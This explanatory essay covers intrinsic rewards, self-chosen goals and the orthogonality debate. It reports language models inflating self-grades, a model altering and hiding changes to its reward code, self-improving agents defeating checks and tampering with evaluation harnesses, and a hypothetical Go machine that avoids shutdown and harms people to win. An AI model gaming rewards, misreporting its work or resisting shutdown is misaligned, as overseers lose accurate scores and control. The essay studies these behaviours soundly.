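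The selected reward also helped on a third task that the search had not used. Averaged over training, agents with this reward succeeded in 45.7% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for agents with only the task reward. Agents with a hand-designed reward that singled out the key and the locked door succeeded in 76.8%.

Metoyer then added an action that sets all four needs to zero. With the selected weights, D starts at about 0.64, which is the most internal reward an agent can collect in an episode. Taking this action on the first step earns all of it. Afterwards, picking up the key or opening the door earns no internal reward, so nothing guides the agent through the steps that lead to success. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate fell from 82.9% to 13.6%, below the 28.6% achieved by agents with no internal reward.

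The reset action did not exist during the search, so the search could not favour rewards that resisted it. Metoyer recommends including in the search any exploits that designers can anticipate. That would help with known exploits, but agents that explore well may find others.

### Goals chosen by the agent

In *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), the agent chooses its own goals, with no outside score to decide between them. Each goal is a state, and its reward function gives 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses between goals in a second, higher-level decision problem, where its situation includes facts about itself, such as how well it expects to do. Gershman calls the value function of this second problem a *subjective function* because it depends on the agent's own state.

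Many subjective functions are possible, and Gershman proposes five criteria for a good one:

1. The agent should cover a wide range of goals without cycling between a few.
2. It should favour goals it can achieve, and move on promptly once it has achieved them.
3. The calculation should reuse what the agent already computes in pursuing a goal.
4. The agent should find it hard to score well by deceiving itself.
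5. The result should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger is part of the state.

Choosing the goal with the highest value fails the first criterion, because the agent would keep picking the nearest easy one. Gershman's alternative is expected prediction error, the total amount by which the agent can expect things to go better than it predicted. The prediction error at step t is

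δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where V̂ is the agent's present estimate of value for that goal. Learning algorithms already calculate this quantity to correct their estimates, which satisfies the third criterion. When the errors are discounted and added up, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would actually get from its starting point, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of that return. The calculation holds V̂ fixed because learning would otherwise change it along the way.

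Suppose an agent in a maze can choose between two rooms as goals. It already knows the way to the first room, which has a value of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.8, so U = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The second room has a value of 0.5, but the agent's estimate is only 0.1, so U = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The agent picks the second room, although the first is worth more. As it learns the way, its estimate rises to 0.5, U falls to 0, and it needs a new goal. A room it can't reach has a value and an estimate of 0, so its U is also 0.

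The sign of the error matters. If a third room has a value of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.5, U is −0.4 and the agent avoids the room. Some earlier curiosity methods used only the size of the error, so an agent using them would be as attracted to this room as to the second one.

The framework is hard to apply in practice because the agent doesn't know V. If it knew that the second room was worth 0.5, its estimate would already be 0.5. It has to predict how much better than expected a goal will turn out to be, perhaps from its progress on similar goals. Gershman says that the agent must anticipate its errors in this way, but the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and it is unclear how well it would handle a very large number of goals.

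Gershman also uses the theory to explain human behaviour. In one study, young children asked to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach, while children asked to play preferred the pencils they had to jump for. Jumping has a less predictable result, so it offers more surprise. But the theory predicts that people seek information when they have underestimated how good things are and avoid it when they have overestimated, so it can explain either behaviour unless researchers measure those estimates separately.

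### Why making everything rewarding gains nothing

An agent that can choose its own reward function might choose one that is always satisfied. The hedonistic chess agent did this by typing the command that made every game score 1, for a total of 10.

If the command is scored by expected prediction error, it is worth nothing to an agent that understands it. The agent expects 10 and gets 10, so U = 10 − 10 = 0. An agent that still expected 6 would score the command at 4 and might try it once, but the advantage would disappear as its estimate rose to 10. The agent could keep its estimate low by learning slowly, but this would lower V, because the agent relies on learning to get better at reaching its goals.

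This protection weakens in a second version of the theory, which mixes value with prediction error:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

Gershman introduces the mixture because an agent that has learned everything should still prefer better outcomes to worse ones. With α = 0.5, the first room scores 0.4 and the second 0.45, so the agent still starts with the second. Once it has learned the way there, that room scores 0.25 and the agent goes back to the first. But the chess command now scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 even when the agent's estimate is perfect, which is more than either room can score. The problem doesn't arise when every goal is a single state, because the agent can't choose a reward function that gives reward in every state. It would arise if designers allowed more general reward functions, as Gershman suggests they could.

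### A test with inferred pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, tested an internal reward that depends on the agent's own state, although the agent does not choose it. Their agent looks for food on a seven-by-seven grid. Its "happiness" combines up to three parts: the food reward, how that reward compares with expectations, and how it compares with a fixed aspiration level. The agent treats negative happiness as a sign of harm and uses it to infer the probability that it is in a hidden state called "pain". The internal reward is happiness minus a multiple of that probability. (These are names for quantities in a program, and the researchers don't present them as feelings.)

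In the "normal" version, one harmful step raises the probability of pain from about 0.22 to 0.70, and one harmless step lowers it to about 0.06. In the "chronic" version, pain persists and the signs of harm are ambiguous. For each environment, the researchers searched 312,130 reward functions, ran each 300 times, and picked the one in each category that led agents to spend the most steps on the food. Agents lived for 2,500 steps when the food stayed put and 5,000 when it moved to another corner every 1,250 steps.

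| Parts of happiness used | Food stays: no pain / normal / chronic | Food moves: no pain / normal / chronic |
|---|---|---|
| Food reward only | 1,859 / 2,280 / 2,266 | 1,587 / 3,102 / 4,143 |
| Food reward and expectations | 1,973 / 2,296 / 2,295 | 2,371 / 3,814 / 4,215 |
| Aspiration level only | 2,272 / 2,269 / 2,270 | 4,171 / 4,173 / 4,178 |
| All three | 2,291 / 2,311 / 2,301 | 4,195 / 4,210 / 4,236 |

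Petrowski and Gašić conclude that modelling its own aversive state improves the agent's performance, but a constant penalty is a simpler and better explanation for the large gains in the first two rows. In the chronic version, harmful signs are equally likely with and without pain, so the probability of pain stays at about 0.78 whatever happens, and the "pain" is a constant penalty. In the top row, happiness is never negative, so even the normal version soon settles at a constant of about 0.05.

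A constant penalty can encourage exploration without any introspection. If estimates start near zero, the penalty works like the maze agent's high starting estimates. Singh and colleagues noticed the same effect from small negative rewards for hunger. An aspiration level also subtracts a constant, which would explain why pain made no significant difference in the third row. The inference itself may still help a little, since the normal version spent 10 more steps on the food than the chronic one when the food stayed in one place and the agent used all three parts.

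When the food moved, the best chronic agent using food reward and expectations scored higher on the external measure than its normal counterpart, even though its internal reward was zero at the food and negative everywhere else. An agent can therefore score high on one of these measures and low on the other.

### One larger agent with a fixed objective

The main objection is that the agent never really changes its objective. We can describe the maze agent as a larger agent whose state includes its position, current goal and estimates, and whose actions include choosing a goal. This larger agent has one fixed rule, to maximise expected prediction error. The second room's score falls from 0.4 to 0 because the estimate changed, while the rule V − V̂ stayed the same. Gershman grants that such a description is always possible. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that we can read their method as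 a special case of RL².

The objection is right about the higher-level objective. Suppose a hospital robot chooses goals by expected prediction error and has learned to deliver medicine reliably. Another delivery scores 0, so it looks for something else to do. Exploring won't show it that this is a mistake, because it judges whatever it discovers by the same rule. (Some philosophers go further and hold that any choice between goals needs a superior goal.)

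Redescribing the agent can also reveal incentives that are hard to see when each choice is considered separately. If the maze agent could erase its estimate for the second room but remember the way there, the room would score 0.4 again on every visit. An agent that added up its prediction errors over its lifetime would have a reason to keep erasing the estimate. Gershman's formula holds the estimate fixed during each choice, so the future gain from erasing it isn't included, but an agent that erased its estimate by accident would still be drawn back to the room.

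Every policy is optimal for some utility function, so even an agent that often changes its goals can be described as having a fixed objective. We can't predict anything about an agent from this description unless we know what the objective is.

Treating the whole system as one larger agent also obscures how the agent works. A maze with 100 squares has 100 possible goals, but once the agent has chosen one, it plans over only 100 positions. The larger agent would have 10,000 combinations of position and goal, with an estimate for each. If each estimate could take just ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of estimates to plan over. Considering one goal at a time takes less computation, but the agent may persist with a poor goal after a better one has appeared. An ideal planner for the larger problem would switch as soon as switching was worthwhile.

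The learned reward can also be separated from the policy in practice. When Zheng and colleagues gave their learned reward to agents with different available actions, it still specified the goal, and the agents learned how to reach it. Describing the system as one large policy with a single fixed objective does not distinguish the reward, which is the part designers can reuse.

Finally, the fixed objective may lie outside the agent. In the corridors, the search for a good reward maximised the number of worms eaten, while the agent it produced mostly pursued actions it hadn't taken recently. If the worms became poisonous halfway through its life, the agent would keep searching the corridors and eating them, because its internal reward would not have changed. To change this behaviour, the designers would have to revise their measure of fitness and run the search again.

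## Language models that grade themselves and agents that edit their own scoring code

The agent in the corridors could not change how its designers counted worms, but other systems have more influence over their own scores. Developers increasingly train language models on the models' own judgements of their answers, and some AI agents can rewrite the code that runs them, which may include the code that computes and records their scores. In these systems, exploration can affect how the reward is produced.

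### Training a model on its own grades

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An external check measured the accuracy of each answer. For summaries it used ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

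| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external check |
| Honest | Yes | The external check |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, the model sees the same prompts, writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1. The only difference is whether the grade counts toward the model's reward.

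On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average in the Selfgrade condition, and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a high grade did not raise the reward. So ordinary overconfidence accounts for more than half of the inflation, and the link to the reward accounts for the rest. On the other two tasks, models in the Honest condition graded themselves about right or slightly too low.

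The training method, REINFORCE, is enough to explain the high grades. As with the litter robots, each of the 500 rounds of training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward than average. The average here is a running average of recent rewards.

Suppose a model grades its own summaries, giving 0.6 in nine attempts out of ten and 1 in the tenth. Its average reward is 0.64, so a grade of 1 is 0.36 above average and a grade of 0.6 is 0.04 below. Training therefore makes grades of 1 more common. Once the model gives a 1 half the time, the average is 0.8 and a 1 is still 0.2 above it, so grades of 1 keep becoming more common until the model nearly always gives them. By then, good and bad summaries earn the same reward, so training no longer favours the good ones.

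The hedonistic chess agent worked out in advance that its command would increase its reward. This model only has to give a high grade now and then for training to make high grades more frequent, so it doesn't need to predict anything or think about its goals. In the Honest condition, the reward depends on the answer and not on the grade, so training doesn't systematically push the model towards higher or more accurate grades, and an overconfident model can stay overconfident.

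### When manipulation beats honest work

Africa and Ting also prove a short lemma about the best policy in such a situation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action always earns 1, and honest actions earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1. If the manipulating action is always available, an agent that always takes it earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return. An agent that works honestly for one step, and then earns the maximum forever, gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating at once is therefore better by at least

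1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

whatever the discount rate. If r is 0.2, one honest step loses at least 0.8.

The conclusion depends heavily on the requirement that manipulation always remains available. If the designers cut off all rewards after the first manipulation, then with a discount factor of 0.9, manipulating earns a total discounted reward of 1, compared with 2 for honest work at 0.2 per step.

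Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. But the maximum grade of 1 accounts for part of the difference, since a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20 on average.

Mistral inflated its grades in the Selfgrade condition, but its accuracy on arithmetic was still 0.75. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums, and training with a reward that didn't depend on its answers did little to erode that ability. The models were small and the tasks simple, and larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly.

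Self-evaluation can also help for a while before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a model's answers to questions about its own solutions, and the model couldn't write down a grade directly. At first its reasoning became much more accurate. With longer training, its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it rated highly. Including the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

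### From flattery to changing the reward

A model that has learned to game one reward might also tamper with another. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested this with a curriculum of training environments, each offering a more serious way to cheat. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. In the last, it had access to a version of its own code and could change its reward. The researchers tested the model in this environment but never trained it there.

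The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. The curriculum clearly made tampering more likely, but it was still rare.

Trial and error explains this result less directly than it explains Llama's grades, because no reward in the last environment had ever reinforced tampering. The model carried over something it had learned from milder forms of cheating. The rule for the litter robots suggests that if training had continued in that environment, even rare tampering could have become more common, because it raised the reward.

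The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, and training it to be harmless made no significant difference. Anthropic stressed how artificial the set-up was. The curriculum rewarded dishonesty, and the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for its plans. They made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave in realistic situations.

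A later study, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), gave 13 models tasks with more ordinary opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or interfering with functions used in evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

The behavior that training rewards also strongly affects how often models cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) started with two models that rarely cheated. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, they cheated on 52% and 13%, respectively, of a set of coding problems with contradictory tests, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary coding training.

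### Agents that rewrite their own code

A self-improving agent has access to its own code by design. Most current ones edit the harness, the code that controls the language model's tools, memory and way of working, without changing the model itself.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent. At each step, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system tests each change, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine needed a proof that a change would help. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of a set of software problems, up from 20%.

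This is a kind of exploration in which each trial is a new version of the agent. Low-scoring versions can stay in the archive, and some later lead to better ones. But the agents can't edit the process that maintains the archive and picks the parents, so performance on the test remains a fixed higher-level objective.

A fixed objective can still be easy to game. In a side experiment, the score measured how well an agent stopped its language model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by defeating the check without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such hacking was more frequent when the code was visible.

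In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure for proposing changes. Some agents added a memory and a record of past performance. When the researchers applied the improved procedures to a new task, grading mathematical proofs, the best resulting agents typically scored 0.63, while the original procedure typically produced agents that scored 0. The agents still couldn't change how the outer process selected or evaluated them.

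### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of self-improving agents for what they call harness tampering. The term covers changes that make an agent look better without making it more capable, and changes that break rules about how the system should run, such as those that limit access, require accurate records of where a result came from, or require every test to be run. The definition includes no condition about intent or whether the change helped the agent, so an accidental bug can count as tampering even if it raised no score.

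The audit covers five systems. Four of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), HyperAgents, ADAS and AFlow, search for better agent designs or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness. The researchers classified each finding by whether the affected code runs an agent, evaluates it, selects it, records results or passes material on to later iterations.

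| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Share for one notable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Running, 42% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | Evaluating, 59% |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | Recording, 30% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | Running, 41% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | Evaluating, 38% |

The best agents at the end of the runs had an average of 5.2 findings for HyperAgents and 3.5 for DGM, and some of these dated from the first ten of 80 to 100 iterations. Each version inherits its parent's code, so an edit can survive just because no later version removed it. Its survival therefore doesn't show that it helped those agents outperform the others.

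### False alarms and findings about scoring

The auditor was itself a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna. To test it, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real changes from three of the systems. Each pair had one tampered edit and one harmless edit, made in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

A false-alarm rate of 6.3% per edit can produce a much higher rate per iteration, because one iteration may contain many edits and a single false alarm is enough to count it. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one among n harmless edits is

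1 − 0.937ⁿ

This is about 28% for 5 edits, 48% for 10 and 73% for 20. Three harmless edits per iteration would give about 18%, which is nearly all of AFlow's rate.

The rate for ADAS is harder to explain this way. Reaching 84.6% would take about 29 harmless edits per iteration, and those would produce about 1.8 false findings per iteration, well above the 1.12 that Luna reported. But this calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and they may not be. An auditor inclined to report about one problem in every change could produce figures like those for ADAS whether or not the problems were real.

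The 6.3% could also be too high, because the researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering and ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. But it could be too low, because the test didn't count false alarms in the rest of each change. The test also used no changes from ADAS or ScientistOne. Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so some true rates could be higher than reported. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's output by hand, but the audit's percentages are better read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look than as the share that contain tampering.

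Many of the 774 findings don't concern scoring. Evaluation code accounts for about 251 findings in HyperAgents and 8 in AFlow, together a third of the total. Given the shares for other roles in the remaining systems, evaluation code can account for at most about 57% of all findings.

An audit finding in evaluation code may not concern the score that decided which agents survived. HyperAgents couldn't alter that part of the process, so if the restriction held, their edits affected other evaluation code. Some of their tasks also consist of judging, such as reviewing papers and grading proofs, so an auditor might mistake code that does the task for code that scores the agent.

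### What access to the reward explains

The comparison between the Honest and Selfgrade conditions gives the strongest evidence about access, because the same models with the same prompts inflated their grades much more when the grades set the reward. A designer who lets a model set its own reward should therefore expect the model to learn to exploit this. Removing the access is often easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which gave a model write access to its evaluator to study hacking, notes that restricting such permissions is generally simpler than altering the model's internal workings.

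Agents can also edit their own code without cheating more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system that kept a rewritten agent only if it did better on data hidden from the agent. The system accepted seven rewrites over eight days. On a separate family of tasks not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, which is still high but below the 39% of an agent that people had developed over two years.

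The scoring rule itself can evolve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers help score coding agents and improve alongside them. Periodically, a new reviewer can replace the old one, and the system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. The coding agent it produced passed 82.1% of the final test tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system with fixed scoring. The search revises a lower-level scoring rule, but the agents don't choose the standard for accepting a new reviewer. A new reviewer has to qualify by matching known correct judgements and, in some runs, by also rejecting work that earlier reviewers wrongly accepted.

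An agent can also misjudge its own work even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to increase sign-ups through a web page and decided for itself whether to keep each change. Its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three lowered them to 91, but the agent approved those too, because they followed standard marketing advice and it couldn't see their effect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of accepted updates can raise an agent's measured score while its true score falls, even if its goals don't change.

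So high scores and poor work aren't evidence that a system wants something new. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward equaled the grade throughout, and the model learned to score well under that rule. The model in Anthropic's experiment did change the code for its reward. It may have been seeking a higher reward or repeating a habit of cheating, and the count of 45 trials doesn't show which. Finding out would take something like the tests on o3, which changed what the model believed about its grader.

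In both experiments, the behaviour also raised the existing reward. An agent that had come to think its reward was mistaken might change it even if that lowered its score, but neither experiment tested this.

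## Would a general intelligence question its final goal?

An agent could conclude that its reward was mistaken only by judging it against some other standard. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent could do this, just as people sometimes ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. They are criticising a common argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. That argument relies on the claim that even a very intelligent machine might keep pursuing a trivial or harmful goal.

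The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a machine far more intelligent than any person whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

### What AlphaGo+++ could think of

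Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Its only goal is to win. People who worry about such machines expect it to work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning.

The two philosophers then list ten thoughts that the machine would apparently never have. For example, it would never conclude that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary, because the machine had to look beyond the board to think of the bribe, and they see no reason why it would stop before considering its own goal.

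They explain the puzzle by separating two meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence is the kind people have, and it includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The argument for catastrophe has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis.
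2. An agent could escape human control only if it could look beyond the task it was given, which takes general intelligence.
3. An agent with general intelligence could also reflect on its final goal and revise it.
4. The orthogonality thesis is therefore credible only for instrumental intelligence.
5. The two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do very serious damage.

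The move from step 2 to step 3 is the weak point. To think of the bribe, AlphaGo+++ needs to know about banks and opponents, but every part of the plan still serves the goal of winning. In the paper's own examples of stepping back, a general gives up a battle to win the war, and an adult lets a child win at chess so they both enjoy the game. In each case, the person drops a lower goal to serve a higher one. AlphaGo+++ has no goal above winning, so these examples don't show that it could question that goal.

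### Four ways to defend the thesis

Müller and Cannon consider four ways to defend the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence. A defender could claim that an intelligent agent cannot reflect on its goals, that it could but would not, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

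Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, rejects two of these defences. Häggström argues that a superintelligent agent must be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it outperforms people in virtually every domain, including ethics. It also makes no sense to say that an agent has revised its goal but doesn't act on the new one, because an AI's goal is what it acts to achieve. How often such an agent would reflect on its final goal is an open question and may depend on its design. Häggström's case therefore rests on the claim that it would almost never revise that goal.

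Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to evaluate whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion to compare the two, and its goal during the comparison is still to make paperclips. It therefore compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal will usually come out ahead. This is an informal version of the theorem on goal preservation that applied to the realistic chess agent, and it has similar exceptions.

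The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worthier than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that instead. Häggström concedes this answer is a little circular, because it assumes stable final goals are possible. The answer also doesn't help predict what a particular machine will do, since we can redescribe any agent that changes its goals as one with a fixed objective.

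### Having a thought and being moved by it

Saying that AlphaGo+++ could reach a thought might mean that it could consider whether a claim is true, or that it could also conclude that the claim is true. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on the list, since people can. But intelligence also helps an agent reject false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

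One of the claims on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means the number of games AlphaGo+++ wins, and killing everyone doesn't change that number, then killing everyone has zero utility and the machine would be right to reject the claim.

Müller and Cannon presumably mean "utility" and "better" in a sense that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. In that sense, AlphaGo+++ could accept much of the list. It might even need to know that stabbing its opponent would hurt, so that it could predict what the opponent would do next. But it could accept that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and still carry on because its only goal is to win at Go.

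Dung also separates moral understanding from moral motivation in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and it allows that a superintelligence might have to be excellent at moral reasoning. It could write outstanding ethics papers and give the best answers about what it ought to do, without any motive to do it. Similarly, in the tests on o3, the late checkpoint could promise its supervisor not to use a tool, but how often it kept the promise depended on what it believed its grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted.

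Knowing what is right might motivate an agent by itself. For this to make every superintelligence moral, three conditions would have to hold, which Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the existence of such truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate those who make them.

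Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would give us little protection. Internalists have to explain amoralists, people who can discuss morality expertly but feel no motivation to act on it. They usually reply that an amoralist isn't making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then began turning everyone into paperclips, but that would give us no reason to expect the machine to stop.

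The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it could be true even if most intelligent machines turned out to be moral. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that a machine would normally acquire both abilities together. Dung answers that being able to recognise what is right is not the same as having the goal of doing it.

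Dung also points out that designers can train a system to become excellent at earning reward from almost any reward function, and takes this as some evidence that intelligence and goals are independent. This shows that skill doesn't depend much on what the reward is for, but it is weaker evidence about final goals, because training can produce different goals from the same reward function, as it did in the two litter robots.

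Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between these extremes. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent that reflects on its goal over time could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order holds, it could settle on only one. But there might instead be a moderate number of stable goals, and designers would then have to make sure that the agent started close enough to a good one.

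### Does choosing a goal require a higher goal?

The paperclip maximiser judged a new goal by its old one because it had no other criterion. More generally, any agent needs a standard to judge one utility function better than another, and that standard acts as a higher goal. Müller and Cannon mention this argument as a possible defence of the orthogonality thesis. If it is correct, nobody can reflect on their highest goals, and people who think they do are mistaken. Müller and Cannon object that those who warn of catastrophe neither state this assumption nor argue for it.

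The assumption leads to a regress. Suppose AlphaGo+++ had the higher goal of improving the world, and gave up Go because of it. It could then question that goal too, and it would need another standard to judge it by.

Pettigrew (2018) finds the same difficulty in people in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Someone who prefers not to have children may wish that they wanted them. A second-order utility, which scores sets of preferences, can represent this wish. But becoming a parent could change the wish as well as the preference, and the person would then need a third-order utility to decide which wish to follow. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order utility should always take priority, since changing either the preference or the wish would remove the conflict between them.

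An agent that tries to revise its goals by making them consistent can notice a conflict between two of them without consulting a higher goal, but the conflict doesn't determine which one it should give up. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adds that concluding you ought to value something is different from coming to value it. For example, a feminist may decide that her values commit her to political activism and remain indifferent to it. AlphaGo+++ has only one goal, so it has no conflict between goals to notice.

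The regress shows that an agent can't justify every standard by appealing to a higher one, but its goals can still change. Training changed what the litter robots pursued without relying on any standard the robots held. Beliefs face a similar regress, because people have to judge new beliefs by ones they already hold, and people still revise their beliefs.

### Why update beliefs and not desires?

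Decision theorists usually assume that evidence changes an agent's probabilities but not its utilities. Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, argues that nothing justifies this assumption. The formal theory would equally allow an agent to update its utilities and keep its probabilities fixed. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, had already developed formal models of preference change.

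The two kinds of update can match. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −2 in any weather, and going without one has a utility of −5 in rain and 0 when it is dry. If the chance of rain is 30%, going without has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5, so you leave the umbrella at home. If a forecast then raises the chance to 60%, the expected utility of going without falls to −3, so you take the umbrella.

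You could reach the same decision by keeping the chance of rain at 30% and changing each utility to

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) · P(s | e) / P(s)

where a is the action, s is the weather and e is the forecast. This doubles the utilities for rain and multiplies those for dry weather by 4/7. Carrying the umbrella is still worth −2 on average, and going without is again worth −3. Someone who saw only your choice couldn't tell whether you had changed your beliefs or your desires.

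This doesn't give AlphaGo+++ a way to question its goal. If a win has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, multiplying the utilities leaves every other outcome at 0. The machine would need evidence that something besides winning matters, and it is unclear what could count as such evidence. A utility function makes no predictions, so an observation can't contradict it the way a dry day can contradict a forecast of rain.

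Evidence can bear on a goal if the agent treats the goal as an estimate of something else. Pettigrew describes a view of people on which there is one correct utility function, and how much a person values something is the average of the values that candidate functions assign to it, weighted by how probable she thinks each function is to be correct. A change in her values is then a change in her beliefs, as it was for the robot that was unsure whether to serve tea or coffee. Pettigrew considers the view implausibly strong, but it suggests a useful test for whether a change of values is a kind of learning.

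Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks it equally likely that being a soldier is worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By age 30 she will be 90% sure of one answer or the other. She will then value being a soldier at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks both outcomes are equally likely, and their average is 5, the same as her current value. She expects to learn something, but she can't predict whether it will raise or lower that value.

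Fernando now wants part of his pension to go to charity, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he expected to learn that giving it to his children was better, he should already have changed his mind, so if he still sees no reason to change it, he can't regard the coming change as learning. A paperclip maximiser could use the same test if it could predict that reflection would make it care about ecosystems. It would have to decide whether the change would be a discovery or a kind of damage.

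### How people change what they care about

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. But people do this more often by trying something and finding that they have come to care about it than by comparing utility functions, which they seldom do.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul examines experiences that can change what a person values. Someone deciding whether to become a parent, or in Paul's thought experiment a vampire, can't know beforehand what the new life will be like. They therefore don't know how much to value one of the options, which makes an ordinary expected utility calculation difficult. Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. This would be exploration in a strong sense, because what they discover may include new preferences.

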